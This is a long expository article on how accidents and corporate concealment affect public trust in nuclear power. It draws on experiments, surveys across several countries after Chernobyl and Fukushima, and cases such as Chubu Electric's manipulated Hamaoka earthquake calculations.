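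At the start, students thought their partner was only slightly more likely than not to split the money evenly, so a fair choice and an unfair one should have been about equally informative. The unfair choice also cost them just 2 yuan compared with the safe option, while the fair one gained them 5. When a lottery decided the split instead of a partner, the effects of good and bad results did not differ significantly. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the pain of betrayal, which bad luck does not cause.

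The evidence is thin, because the difference between the effects of good and bad news was only borderline significant. It disappeared in a second study, in which the researchers simply told students that the partner had an 80% or a 20% chance of choosing the even split.

The imbalance also appears outside nuclear power and the West. *Is Bad Always Stronger Than Good* (Liang, 2026) reports a preregistered online experiment in China in which bad news about other people's trustworthiness lowered trust in people generally more than good news raised it. Prompting participants to think in collectivist or individualist terms made no significant difference.

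### What people believed beforehand

Nuclear power was an unusual choice for a test of good and bad news, because many people already disliked it. These people may give bad news about reactors more weight because it fits what they believe, rather than because it is bad.

Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) describe two surveys in *New Information and Social Trust*, one about the nuclear industry and one about the food industry. People who distrusted an industry reported less trust in it than others did, whether the news was good or bad. Those who distrusted the nuclear industry also judged bad news more informative than good news, and saw the good news as less positive than other people did.

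White and Eiser told participants that the same twelve events, six good and six bad, had happened in either the nuclear industry or the less negatively viewed pharmaceutical industry. Bad news had the larger effect for the nuclear industry, but good news did for the pharmaceutical industry. Eiser and White describe a similar reversal for food additives. An earlier experiment had found that people trusted a message that a food colouring was harmful more than one that it was safe, which supports Slovic's point about credibility. In later work this happened only among people who already had a poor opinion of colourings, and with vitamins good news tended to have the larger effect.

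In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food, at a time when public opinion leaned against it, and grouped them by their views. Bad news had more impact overall, mostly because participants with clear views for or against the food interpreted events in line with those views. Bad news also had more impact among people with intermediate attitudes. This is the best support for Slovic's principle in any of these surveys, because people without a strong opinion have little prior belief for the news to confirm.

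Even trust that an experiment has just created can have this effect. Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, ran an experimental survey of 393 student nurses about risks at work. Open communication raised their trust in risk management less than a lack of communication lowered it. Later bad news reduced trust only among students whose trust was already low, and good news increased it only among those whose trust was already high.

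Under Bayes' theorem, two residents can start from different opinions, but if they agree about how careful and careless operators behave, the same news should multiply their odds that an operator is careful by the same ratio. Reading the same news differently implies that they disagree about that behaviour. Suppose a suspicious resident thinks careless operators hide nearly everything, and so have a quiet year with probability 0.98 and a discovered cover-up with probability 0.02. With the earlier figures for careful operators, a discovery halves this resident's odds, and restoring them takes 69 quiet years. The resident learns almost nothing from a quiet year, because a careless operator would very probably have one too.

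### Promises, false alarms and missed dangers

Some good news, such as a policy of careful staff selection and training, has more diagnostic value than a quiet year, because a policy governs what happens on many occasions, while an event happens once. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, sorted Slovic's items into events and policies, then repeated the comparison in a smaller study with new items. The table shows the average increase in trust for good news and the average decrease for bad news.

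| Study | Kind of news | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovic's items (maximum 7) | Events | 2.50 | 5.10 |
| Slovic's items (maximum 7) | Policies | 3.64 | 4.35 |
| New items (maximum 3) | Events | 0.83 | 1.55 |
| New items (maximum 3) | Policies | 1.69 | 1.68 |

In both studies the asymmetry was much weaker for policies than for events, and with the new items it vanished. An operator that wants people's trust might therefore do better to adopt rules that limit its own behaviour than to publicise individual successes. But participants took each policy as fact, whereas real residents may have only the operator's word for it. A careless operator can announce a training programme as easily as a careful one, so the announcement alone is weak evidence that the operator is careful.

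Not every mistake is bad news. A manager judging whether a plant is in danger can miss a real danger or raise a false alarm. White and Eiser (2006), in *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, asked participants how their trust would change after each kind of error and after correct decisions, when managers either were or were not open about what had happened.

In the nuclear version of this research, trust rose by 0.37 on average after managers treated a situation as dangerous and fell after they treated it as safe. Whether they had been right made no significant difference. Trust rose more when managers shut the plant and warned residents because of a faulty warning system, then openly admitted the false alarm, than when they correctly spotted a real danger. Trust fell steeply only when managers missed a danger and hid it.

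White and Eiser explain the result by diagnostic value. Shutting down a reactor costs the operator money, and an operator that cares mainly about money will be slow to do it. A false alarm is therefore evidence that the managers put safety first, even though their judgment was wrong. This applies to a single false alarm, and Eiser and White expect people to lose patience after several in a row. They also found that when participants read about a doctor who wrongly judged a situation to be safe, their trust in doctors generally fell, though by less than their trust in that doctor.

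### Does the principle apply to trust or to confidence?

Earle's review of the research, *Trust in Risk Management* (2010), separates trust from confidence much as Earle and Siegrist's model does. *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* (2013) describes what Earle and like-minded researchers conclude from the distinction. They argue that confidence is fragile, because a single event that violates the expected standard can destroy it. Trust comes from shared values, so it is resilient, and good and bad news affect it about equally. On this view, Slovic and most of those who repeated his study were measuring confidence, and the asymmetry principle does not apply to trust.

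Some of the evidence fits this view. People who already trust an industry are less affected by bad news about it, and a false alarm, though a failure of performance, can raise trust because it shows good priorities. But the most damaging items on Slovic's list included falsified records, a cover-up and a lie to the government, which are failures of honesty more than of competence. They are also rare immoral acts, which Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues found people weigh most heavily when judging character.

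Shared values may therefore protect an operator much better against news of errors than against news of lies. A resident who believes that the operator cares about safety can blame a leak on bad luck. If the operator then lies about the leak, the resident has a reason to doubt that it cares about safety.

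## What nuclear accidents do to trust, and for how long

The students who rated Slovic's invented news items were only predicting how they would react. To find out what a real accident does to trust, researchers need to know what people thought beforehand. They have that information only by luck, because nobody knows when an accident will happen. Researchers in the Netherlands had it in 1986, when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Others in Switzerland, China, Japan and Britain had it in March 2011, when a tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and three of its reactors melted down.

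### The Netherlands after Chernobyl

*Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* (1989) reports a Dutch study that questioned the same citizens four times: two months before the accident, then one, six and nineteen months after it. Hostility to nuclear energy had risen at one month and partly subsided by six months. But at nineteen months, at the end of 1987, attitudes were more antinuclear than in any earlier survey.

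After the accident, people thought a catastrophe at a Dutch plant was far more probable than before, and their estimates rose steadily until the last interview. Perceived benefits did not change at first but slipped later. Over time, people's overall attitudes followed their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe more closely. The panel measured beliefs, attitudes and intentions rather than trust, so it is evidence only about perceived risk and acceptance.

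### Switzerland after Fukushima

In *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, Visschers and Siegrist (2013) measured trust in a panel of 790 Swiss people five months before Fukushima and again directly after it. Trust, acceptance and perceived benefits fell, and perceived risk rose. But people's trust before the accident strongly predicted their trust afterwards, and trust was still closely linked to perceived risks and benefits. The accident seems to have lowered trust across the population without much changing who trusted more and who trusted less.

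In *Acceptance of nuclear power*, Siegrist and Visschers (2013) report a separate mail survey over a longer period, in which 463 people in German-speaking Switzerland answered in autumn 2010, March 2011 and October 2011. Acceptance fell only moderately on average, and people's answers were highly correlated across the three dates. People who return three questionnaires about nuclear power may have firmer opinions than most, in which case the survey understates how much Swiss opinion changed.

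Some people did switch sides. *Why have some people changed their attitudes toward nuclear power* (Siegrist, Sütterlin and Keller, 2014) compares telephone surveys of the same 561 people about 15 months before the accident and about 20 months after it. Respondents saw somewhat more risk in nuclear power after the accident, but this did not explain why some supporters had become opponents. Those people switched mainly because they now saw less benefit in it. Bearth and Siegrist, writing mostly about Germany, suggest that this may have happened because people heard after the accident that other energy sources could replace reactors quickly, cleanly and cheaply, and so no longer saw the point of keeping a risky one.

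Swiss support for nuclear energy had recovered little by 2014. In *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima*, Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic (2016) polled a new sample of Swiss people each year from 2012 to 2014, using a scale from 1 (in favour of nuclear energy) to 4 (against). The average was 2.9 in the first two years and 2.8 in the third. They had not asked the question before the accident, but they cite a yearly Swiss survey in which worry about radioactive contamination rose from 5.1 out of 10 in 2010 to 5.7 in 2011, after staying between 4.9 and 5.3 since 2003. In February 2011, a month before the accident, 51.2% of voters in the canton of Berne had backed a new reactor. Soon after the accident the country decided to phase out nuclear power, a much sharper change than the one in average Swiss opinion.

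### Living near a Chinese plant

Lianyungang, home of the Tianwan nuclear plant, is about 1,960 kilometres from Fukushima, closer than any other Chinese city with a nuclear plant. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of the Fukushima nuclear accident on the risk perception of residents*, surveyed 300 of its residents in August 2008 and a separate sample of 368 within a month of the accident. The scores below are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

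| Measure | 2008 | 2011 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the government and power companies | 3.15 | 2.81 | −0.34 |
| Perceived risk | 2.82 | 4.62 | +1.80 |
| Perceived benefit | 3.27 | 2.50 | −0.77 |
| Acceptance | 3.34 | 2.65 | −0.69 |

Trust changed least. Residents saw vividly what a reactor can do, but they learned much less from the accident about Chinese officials. Because the surveys were two and a half years apart, the changes may also have had other causes.

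Huang and colleagues estimated that residents who scored one point higher on trust scored roughly 0.3 higher on acceptance, other things being equal. On that estimate, the 0.34 fall in trust directly explains only about 0.1 of the 0.69 fall in acceptance. The fall in trust could explain more if it also made people see more risk, as the causal chain predicts. But the estimate comes mostly from comparing residents with one another, and the researchers found that such comparisons predicted a bigger drop over time than occurred.

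The nearer people lived to the plant, the more they reacted. Residents within ten kilometres had been among its strongest supporters, and their acceptance generally dropped from about 5 to between 2 and 3. On questions about nuclear power in the country as a whole, many former supporters became neutral, and opposition grew by only 6 to 11 points. It grew by 41 points when people were asked about a plant in their own city.

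Researchers returned to the area three years after the accident. *The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China* (2018) reports that trust, acceptance, perceived risk and perceived benefit had all recovered to different degrees, and that acceptance had recovered most in the groups where it had fallen furthest. However, opposition to a plant in residents' own city was still higher than before the accident, and residents had become much less tolerant of serious incidents. In 2011, half of them had been willing to accept one "serious incident" every 150 years, which was already a strict standard.

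### Japan and Britain

Poortinga, Aoyagi and Pidgeon (2013), in *Public perceptions of climate change and energy futures*, compared national surveys from Japan and Britain before and after the 2011 Fukushima accident. In January 2007, 19% of Japanese respondents agreed that current rules and regulations were sufficient to control nuclear power. In July 2011, only 9% did. The share willing to accept new reactors if they would help to tackle climate change fell from just over 30% to just over 20%. *Risk Perception and Anxiety Regarding Radiation* describes another pair of national surveys, which ranked 51 hazards by how anxious people were about them. A nuclear accident ranked 19th in 2008 and second in 2012.

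Japanese people had little trust in the institutions that manage nuclear power even before the Fukushima disaster. Two workers had died in an accident at a uranium plant in Tokai-mura in 1999, a steam explosion at the Mihama plant had killed four more, and an earthquake in 2007 had caused a leak of radioactive water at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. Trust had already halved by July 2011, a year before a parliamentary commission concluded that the disaster was man-made.

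In Britain, the share agreeing that the government adequately regulates nuclear power rose from 32% in 2005 to 41% in 2010. Nobody repeated the question after Fukushima in the surveys that Poortinga and colleagues used, so those surveys cannot show how the accident affected trust in British regulation. The closest substitute is a question from August 2011, in which 31% were confident that the country was prepared to handle a major nuclear accident.

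Acceptance and perceived risk are easier to track, and neither got worse. Between 2010 and August 2011, the share of Britons who were very or fairly concerned about nuclear power fell from 54% to 47%, and the share who thought its risks outweighed its benefits fell from 36% to 28%. The share who wanted more nuclear power stations rose from 17% to 23%. Some of this may be because the survey moved from home interviews in 2010 to an online questionnaire in 2011. More people gave no opinion on each question in 2011, and on the number of power stations that share rose from 7% to 14%. Polls closer to the accident did find a drop in support, but *Reconciling nuclear risk* (Jones, Elgueta and Eiser, 2015) describes it as moderate and short-lived.

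In 2008, Pidgeon, Poortinga and a colleague predicted that British support for nuclear power would change dramatically after a major accident anywhere in the world, because so much of it was reluctant acceptance. Poortinga (2014), in *Nuclear Accidents and Public Opinion*, compares that prediction with the results and concludes that any effect had vanished within months.

### Why opinion fell further in some countries

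Distance is the obvious explanation, and research on Chernobyl supports it. Huang and colleagues cite figures from Ortwin Renn showing that opposition rose by more than 30% in Finland, Greece and Yugoslavia, by 12–18% in Britain, France and the Netherlands, and by almost nothing in the United States. Renn concluded that the effect was larger and lasted longer where more fallout had landed and where more people had been undecided about nuclear power.

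Studies conflict on whether the Fukushima accident turned opinion against nuclear power more in countries near Japan or in those further away. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (2017), which analysed a survey of more than 23,000 people in 41 countries, found that support fell more in countries closer to Japan. Kim, Kim and Kim (2013) had reported that opinion turned more negative further away. Both analyses relied on a survey taken after the accident, so they depended on people's memories of their earlier opinions, which are unreliable. In the Dutch panel, the change people reported was only weakly related to the change researchers had observed. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* (Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues, 2018) also found that people overestimated how far their opinions had shifted.

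Bauer and colleagues used polls from 1996 to 2016 for at least 23 countries other than Japan. Apart from dependence on nuclear power, physical factors such as distance explained little of a country's response to Fukushima. Its response to earlier accidents and its long-term acceptance of nuclear power explained more. Distance cannot explain the contrast between Switzerland and Britain, which are about equally far from Fukushima.

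It does help to explain Japan, though perhaps for a different reason. A meltdown at home is direct evidence about one's own regulator. Britons could learn from Fukushima that reactors can fail, but they could learn little about British inspectors. Jones and colleagues list the ways in which supporters can reconcile an accident with their views: they can call it a freak event, say that it could not happen here, stress the benefits of nuclear power, or argue that the accident will make the industry safer. A month after Fukushima, they asked 140 people on a University of Sheffield mailing list to design an electricity supply for Britain. These respondents included about as much nuclear power as a different group had a year earlier, and supporters mostly defended this by stressing that the country needed it. A university mailing list does not represent Britain well, but the result agrees with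 the national polls.

The Swiss panel is good evidence that prior trust matters for individuals, but whether it matters for whole countries is harder to say. The British trusted regulation more than the Japanese did and reacted less, but the accident happened in Japan, and the Swiss and British surveys asked different questions.

A comparison of press coverage in four European countries, cited by Bearth and Siegrist, found that German and Swiss newspapers focused on what Fukushima meant for reactors at home, while French and British newspapers focused on the tsunami. According to Poortinga, who gives counts from the same research, the German press carried 35 statements on whether Fukushima showed that nuclear energy is uncontrollable, and 32 said that it did. The British press carried nine, and eight said that it did. British newspapers raised the question much less often, but they were about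 as likely to draw that conclusion when they did.

Coverage may reflect opinion as well as shape it, and some evidence counts against a strong media effect. In the 41-country study, press freedom made no difference to how far support fell. Kristiansen and colleagues report that two leading Swiss newspapers became negative about nuclear energy after the accident, but within a year were writing about its benefits roughly as much as before. Swiss opinion, however, had barely recovered by 2014.

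People also interpret the same news differently. In *The impact of accident attention, ideology, and environmentalism on American attitudes*, Besley and Oh (2014) used surveys of an American online panel that happened to span two disasters. The surveys asked about nuclear energy in early 2010, later that year after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, and just after Fukushima. The spill offers a comparison because it had nothing to do with reactors. If any energy disaster makes people warier of energy companies, the spill should have worsened opinion of nuclear power too. Besley and Oh's main aim was to test whether an accident's effect on people's views depends on how closely they follow the news and what they already believe. Kristiansen and colleagues cite a separate study that found a striking example, in which conservatives saw nuclear power as less risky after Fukushima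 than before.

The last possible explanation is what governments did. British ministers quickly reaffirmed the commitment to nuclear power that they had inherited from the previous Labour government, so voters heard little disagreement between the main parties. Germany and Switzerland decided to close their reactors. If a government announces that the country can manage without nuclear power, its citizens have reason to think that nuclear power is less useful, and Swiss supporters became opponents because they saw less benefit in it. But governments were also responding to voters. Bearth and Siegrist think that German politicians changed course partly because they feared losing the public's trust just before elections. A government's commitment to nuclear power does not reliably protect public support either, since in the 41-country study support fell more in countries that were building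 new reactors.

Of these explanations, the local meaning of the accident and the perceived need for nuclear power have the best support. Distance and media coverage probably contributed, but neither alone explains the differences. The effects are hard to separate because the evidence is observational and countries that differed in one respect usually differed in several.

### Has trust recovered along with support?

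In Japan, both had partly recovered by 2016. *Risk Perceptions and Amplification Effects over Time* (2022) compares online surveys of 829 people in 2010, 1,102 in 2013 and 1,471 in 2016. The table shows answers from outside Tohoku, the region that includes Fukushima.

| Answer | 2010 | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly against more nuclear plants | 8.0% | 24.2% | 17.9% |
| Concerned or very concerned about nuclear safety | not asked | 66.5% | 54.9% |

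Distrust of the government and of TEPCO, the company that operated the Fukushima plant, fell more slowly than concern did. In 2016 just over half of respondents still distrusted TEPCO to manage nuclear safety, and 46% distrusted the government. In both 2013 and 2016, more than half disagreed that the government had done enough to prevent another accident. The researchers asked about trust in nuclear safety only after the disaster, so the surveys cannot show how much trust had to rise to return to its earlier level.

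An earlier accident, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, had similarly mixed effects. Bauer and colleagues note that American support for nuclear power had been falling since the mid-1970s, so the accident reinforced an existing decline. But Huang and colleagues cite research that found long-term effects on trust in public officials among people who lived nearby.

In some countries, support for nuclear power has since risen well above its pre-accident level. In France's official risk barometer, opposition to building nuclear plants was still high at 45% in 2020, nine years after Fukushima, but fell to 25% by 2024. Fading memories of the accident would probably have produced a slower and steadier decline, so something else must have changed people's minds.

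*2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) reports that support for nuclear energy in the United States grew from about half of the public in 1983 to 77% in May 2026. Bisconti, the polling firm, has ties to the nuclear industry. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, published a Bisconti poll in 2006, and the 2026 report, which names no funder, includes advice on making undecided people more favourable. Much of the support is mild, with 30% strongly in favour and 5% strongly opposed. As at Tianwan, the support also has limits. Bisconti cites a 2026 Gallup poll in which 53% of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their own area.

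Bisconti links the high support to worry about energy. Among people who called energy a very serious problem, 44% strongly favoured nuclear power, compared with 20% of everyone else.

The French question about building plants and the American question about using nuclear energy both measure acceptance, so neither series can show whether trust also returned. Bisconti asks Americans to rate sources of information about nuclear energy. Safety experts at a nearby plant and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, rank near the top, and elected officials near the bottom. The firm says these findings have been consistent over time, which suggests that the regulator's good standing did not drive the recent rise in support. It also cautions that people may be reacting to an impressive name rather than to anything they know about the organisation.

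Of these studies, only the Tianwan surveys tracked both trust and acceptance from before an accident to several years after it, and both had partly recovered by the end. But the surveys cover one Chinese city, where the accident was far away in another country and trust had fallen by only a third of a point. People in Japan had far more reason to doubt their own institutions, and many still doubted them five years later.

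## Concealment by nuclear operators and fossil fuel companies

In Japan, the Fukushima accident and the discovery of the misconduct behind it came close together, so surveys from those years cannot show which lowered trust more. The effect of concealment is easier to isolate in cases where a company hid something and nobody was hurt. A well-documented one came to light in 2026 at Hamaoka, a nuclear plant on the Pacific coast. Its operator, Chubu Electric Power, had for years given the regulator misleading earthquake calculations for reactors that had not run since 2011.

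### How Chubu Electric chose its earthquake

The Hamaoka plant stands where scientists expect a very large earthquake along the Nankai Trough, and Chubu Electric shut it in May 2011 at the government's request. To restart reactors 3 and 4, the company had to convince the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which Japan created after Fukushima, that they met stricter safety rules. Approval depended heavily on the standard ground motion, the strongest shaking that a plant must be able to withstand.

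Engineers estimate this shaking by simulating possible earthquakes. Because a fault can break in many slightly different ways, they repeat the simulation with new random numbers, and each run produces a different wave. In January 2019 Chubu Electric told the regulator that for each case it produced 20 waves, averaged them and chose the wave closest to the average as representative.

The company said it identified the "closest" wave by comparing response spectra, curves that show how violently each wave would shake structures that sway quickly or slowly. It said that it added up the differences between each wave's curve and the average curve for north–south, east–west and vertical motion, then took the wave with the smallest total, a rule that leaves no room for discretion.

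In fact, staff had two ways of picking the representative wave, according to Chubu Electric's *報告の概要* (2026), the summary of a report that the company filed on 31 March 2026. In one, used from 2012 at the latest, they produced many sets of 20 waves, each with its own representative wave, and kept the set whose representative suited them. As an invented example, suppose that the representative waves for one earthquake average 1,000 gal (a unit of acceleration; gravity is about 980 gal) and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30. Someone who draws one set will probably get something near 1,000, but someone who draws 100 sets and keeps the lowest will get about 925. Repetition alone can therefore lower the figure, even when the procedure looks honest.

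At a meeting in May 2018, the regulator told Chubu Electric to include an earthquake on the A-17 fault, close to the plant, and to assume that ruptures could start nearer the surface. The company moved the upper limit for ruptures from 8 kilometres deep to 5, a harsher assumption. Staff could then no longer find a suitable representative wave by drawing more sets, so they turned to back-fitting. They pooled all the waves they had, for example 100 sets of 20, and chose as the representative one that stayed within the design curve. They then picked 19 others from the pool so that the chosen wave lay closest to the average of the 20. For earthquakes on the boundary between tectonic plates, where they expected strong shaking, they used back-fitting from the start.

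An inspector who checked the 20 waves in a back-fitted set would not have detected this, because the representative wave really was the closest to the set's average. The inspector would have needed to see the discarded waves as well.

In March, the company counted at least 105 of 225 cases in which staff had used repeated drawing. Documents confirmed back-fitting in only three cases, but people the company interviewed put the number at 80. *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that in September a committee of outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of the 225 cases.

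Kamisawa (2026) suggests a motive in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, an article for the anti-nuclear Citizens' Nuclear Information Center. Chubu Electric had set its design curve for this part of the site at 1,200 gal horizontally and 600 vertically, and Kamisawa guesses that staff wanted no simulated earthquake to go much above those figures. The guess is plausible because, by the company's own account, staff searched for waves that fitted inside the design curve. In March the company said it had not been able to establish how far the manipulation lowered the final estimate.

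### How the manipulation came out

From August 2018, employees in the company's nuclear civil engineering department repeatedly complained that the documents for the regulator did not describe how staff really chose the waves, but nobody corrected the documents. Whistleblowers reported the falsification in 2019 and 2021, and senior managers dismissed their concerns, according to *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026), from the industry news service World Nuclear News. In September 2023 the regulator settled the plant's standard ground motion without knowing any of this.

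According to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Submits N-Plant Data Fraud Report* (2026), the regulator learned of the problem from an outside tip in February 2025 and contacted the company on 15 May. After the first meeting, company staff told the president that they could deal with the questions on technical grounds, but did not mention any irregularity. Three more meetings followed. In October the regulator asked for the contractor's original simulation reports, which contained traces of both methods. Staff went to the compliance office in late November and to the president on 2 December. The company told the regulator on 18 December and its own board on 23 December.

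On 5 January 2026, Chubu Electric's president, Kingo Hayashi, announced that the company might have underestimated the earthquake risk at its nuclear plant, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric May Have Underestimated N-Plant Quake Risks* (2026). The regulator stopped its review that month.

In July, the regulator's staff reported that Chubu Electric had overwritten data after the investigation began. The regulator's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, told reporters, "We suspect there was a cover-up" (Jiji Press, *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up*, 2026). According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, he added, "I feel there was malicious intent." If he is right, the company was hiding evidence of its earlier concealment while it was supposedly helping the regulator investigate.

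The nuclear division had also kept a separate problem from Chubu Electric's directors. It had asked contractors to change the specifications of safety works without involving the purchasing department, and in May 2019 the contractors asked for new terms and payment. Chubu Electric's *経済産業大臣への報告の概要* (2026), a report to the industry minister, shows that the head of the division learned of the request the following month and did not tell the board. The president heard about it in July 2025. That account mentions no falsified safety figures, but it suggests that the division was used to withholding bad news.

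### Resignations and wider doubts

The lawyers' committee delivered its report on 11 September 2026. Three days later Hayashi and the chairman, Satoru Katsuno, announced their resignations, and the company said it would withdraw its applications to restart the two reactors. The committee did not link either man directly to the manipulation. But it found that top managers had made an early restart a key business target and harshly reprimanded the team responsible for the slow review, and that this pressure might have pushed staff into wrongdoing, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). Hayashi said regaining public trust was the company's top priority and that it would apply again after reforming itself.

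In November the company submitted an improvement plan and announced penalties for seven former executives. It asked Katsuno, who had already retired, to return half of six months' pay, and it will require a former head of nuclear civil engineering to return half of two years' salary. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) reports that Hayashi was not punished because the company had not confirmed any direct involvement.

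Shizuoka Prefecture's *中部電力株式会社による不正行為に係る申し入れ* (2026), a letter from the governor to the head of the regulator's secretariat, said the case had damaged residents' trust in both the company and the nuclear business, and asked for changes to the review system that had accepted the earthquake figures. On 21 January, the day of the letter, the prefecture began rechecking the radiation measurements that Chubu Electric takes around the plant. Until then, according to a briefing for the 浜岡原子力発電所周辺環境安全連絡会 (2026), a local safety liaison council, officials had treated the company's measurements as correct when they combined them with their own. Nobody had accused the company of falsifying radiation readings, but officials had reason to doubt them because it had lied about other numbers that outsiders could not check.

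The Hamaoka case also gives people reasons both to trust and to doubt the regulator. The regulator followed up a tip, kept asking until it got the original documents, and stopped the review. Kamisawa argues that it should have checked the supporting data years earlier, and that its failure to do so calls its purpose into question. Both readings are fair, because the inspectors took the warning seriously but had missed the problem until they received it.

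### What Japanese polls can show

The published polls cannot be used to compare trust before and after 5 January 2026, because the national polls on either side of that date measured acceptance rather than trust.

| Pollster and date | For restarting reactors | Against | No opinion or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asahi, 2013 | 28% | – | – |
| Jiji, July 2022 | 48.4% | 27.9% | 23.8% |
| Asahi, February 2023 | 51% | 42% | – |
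| Jiji, December 2025 | 44.7% | 26.1% | 29.2% |
| Asahi, February 2026 | 51% | 35% | 14% |

The Jiji figures come from Jiji Press' *Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants* (2025), published less than a month before the disclosure. The Asahi newspaper polled about six weeks after the disclosure, and Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported the result in *Over Half of Japanese Support Restarting Nuclear Power Plants* (2026). Support and opposition are both higher in the Asahi poll, more likely because the two pollsters get very different shares of undecided answers than because the scandal raised both. The last two rows are therefore not a sound before-and-after comparison.

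It is fairer to compare the Asahi polls with one another. Support in February 2026 matched the level reported in World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts* (2023), and opposition was seven points lower. National Herald's *Japan slowly returns to nuclear power 15 years after Fukushima disaster* compares the 2026 figure with 28% in 2013. Acceptance clearly did not collapse in the weeks after the disclosure. But a comparison across three years could miss a modest drop, and the February poll was taken before the suspicion of a cover-up in July and the lawyers' findings in September.

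Politicians also seem to have thought that nuclear power had not become a political liability. Although the data fraud had renewed concern about safety, many parties were still re-evaluating nuclear power ahead of the February general election, according to Jiji Press' *2026 POLLS* (2026).

JAERO's *原子力に関する世論調査* (2025) may offer a better comparison. JAERO, a foundation that spreads knowledge about the peaceful use of nuclear energy, has surveyed Japanese opinion since 2006. In October 2024, 58.1% of its 1,200 respondents accepted the use of nuclear power for the time being. If the 2025 and 2026 surveys were also conducted in October, they came before and after the disclosure and would show any change in acceptance.

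Trust is harder to track. The regulator commissions a yearly study of its own reputation, and *原子力規制委員会広報総合評価・分析* (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2026) describes an online survey of at least 150 people in each of Japan's 47 prefectures. The survey asks how far people trust the authority as a source of information about nuclear matters, but it does not ask about Chubu Electric, and its samples are too small to detect a local effect. Even with perfectly random sampling, a result from 150 people in Shizuoka would have a margin of error of about eight points either way, and a year-to-year change would have to exceed about 11 points to stand out from chance.

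The study also included online discussions with 30 people, held between 18 and 23 December 2025. The first took place on the day Chubu Electric confessed to the regulator. Most participants had heard of the regulator but could not say what it did. Both supporters and opponents of restarts felt that nobody had properly explained why reactors counted as safe or by what criteria. The study estimates that awareness of the regulator has fallen from 70–80% after its creation to about 50%, and recommends making it better known because people who know of it trust it more. That may confuse cause and effect, since people who trust official bodies may also pay more attention to them. People who first hear of the regulator through Hamaoka might not trust it more as a result.

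### Tokyo Electric and the Kori 1 blackout

Hamaoka had a close precedent at Tokyo Electric. In August 2002 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, then Japan's regulator, announced that the company had probably falsified inspection records in 29 cases at its three nuclear plants, dating from the late 1980s onwards. Some of the records hid cracks in core shrouds, the steel cylinders that surround the fuel. An engineer who had inspected the reactors for General Electric had alerted the Japanese government by letter in 2000. Officials took two years to make the matter public and meanwhile gave Tokyo Electric the engineer's name.

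The agency judged that the cracks posed no immediate danger, but the chairman and the president resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut all 17 of its reactors for inspection. Fukushima and Niigata prefectures, which hosted the plants, withdrew their consent to the use of fuel containing recycled plutonium. The company therefore lost much of its local acceptance because of the falsification, even though there had been no accident. In a January 2007 survey, few Japanese respondents thought the rules for nuclear power were sufficient, but the survey also followed the deaths at Tokai-mura and Mihama, so it does not isolate the effect of the falsified records.

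Tokyo Electric's next concealment followed the March 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi. For two months, the company spoke of "core damage" and avoided the word "meltdown". Its emergency manual required staff to declare a meltdown once more than 5% of a reactor's core was damaged, and the company's damage estimates passed that level within days. The company maintained for years that it had no definition of the term, but in February 2016, after persistent questions from Niigata Prefecture, it admitted that the manual contained one.

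That June, a panel of lawyers reported that Masataka Shimizu, president in 2011, had sent a vice-president a message during a press conference telling him not to use the word. The panel thought Shimizu had understood this to be the wish of the prime minister's office, but politicians who had served there denied giving any such instruction. Naomi Hirose, president by then, apologised and called it a cover-up.

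By 2016 most people had known for five years that the reactors had melted down. The admission gave them new information only about Tokyo Electric's honesty, so surveys just before and just after it could have separated the effect of the concealment from that of the accident. The surveys described in the last section, from 2010, 2013 and 2016, are too far apart to do this. They do show that distrust of Tokyo Electric fell more slowly than concern about nuclear safety, as one would expect if people objected partly to the company's dishonesty.

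*The improvised expert* (Takahashi 2024) offers better evidence for that reading. Takahashi studied how experts tried to win back public confidence in food from Fukushima, and reports that after 2011 Japanese critics spoke of a "nuclear village" of politicians, officials, utilities, academics and journalists who did one another favours. They also spoke of retired bureaucrats who took jobs in the industries they had overseen, and of scholars who served as the government's flunkies. Takahashi notes that these terms attack officials' integrity, not their competence. This is an interpretation of public language and doesn't measure how many people shared the complaint. But a company would not normally face such accusations for a mere mistake.

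South Korea's best-known case began on the evening of 9 February 2012 at Kori 1, the country's oldest reactor, near Busan. The reactor was shut for refuelling when an error during a test cut its outside power supply, and an emergency diesel generator failed to start. For 12 minutes the plant had no mains or generator power to cool the fuel. The water around the fuel warmed by about 20 degrees Celsius but stayed far below boiling, and nobody was hurt.

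The plant's managers decided not to report the blackout. The blackout became public about a month later because a member of Busan's city council overheard people discussing it in a restaurant and asked the plant about it. The regulator, the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission, ordered the reactor to stay shut, and prosecutors charged several managers. Kori 1 restarted that August and closed permanently in 2017.

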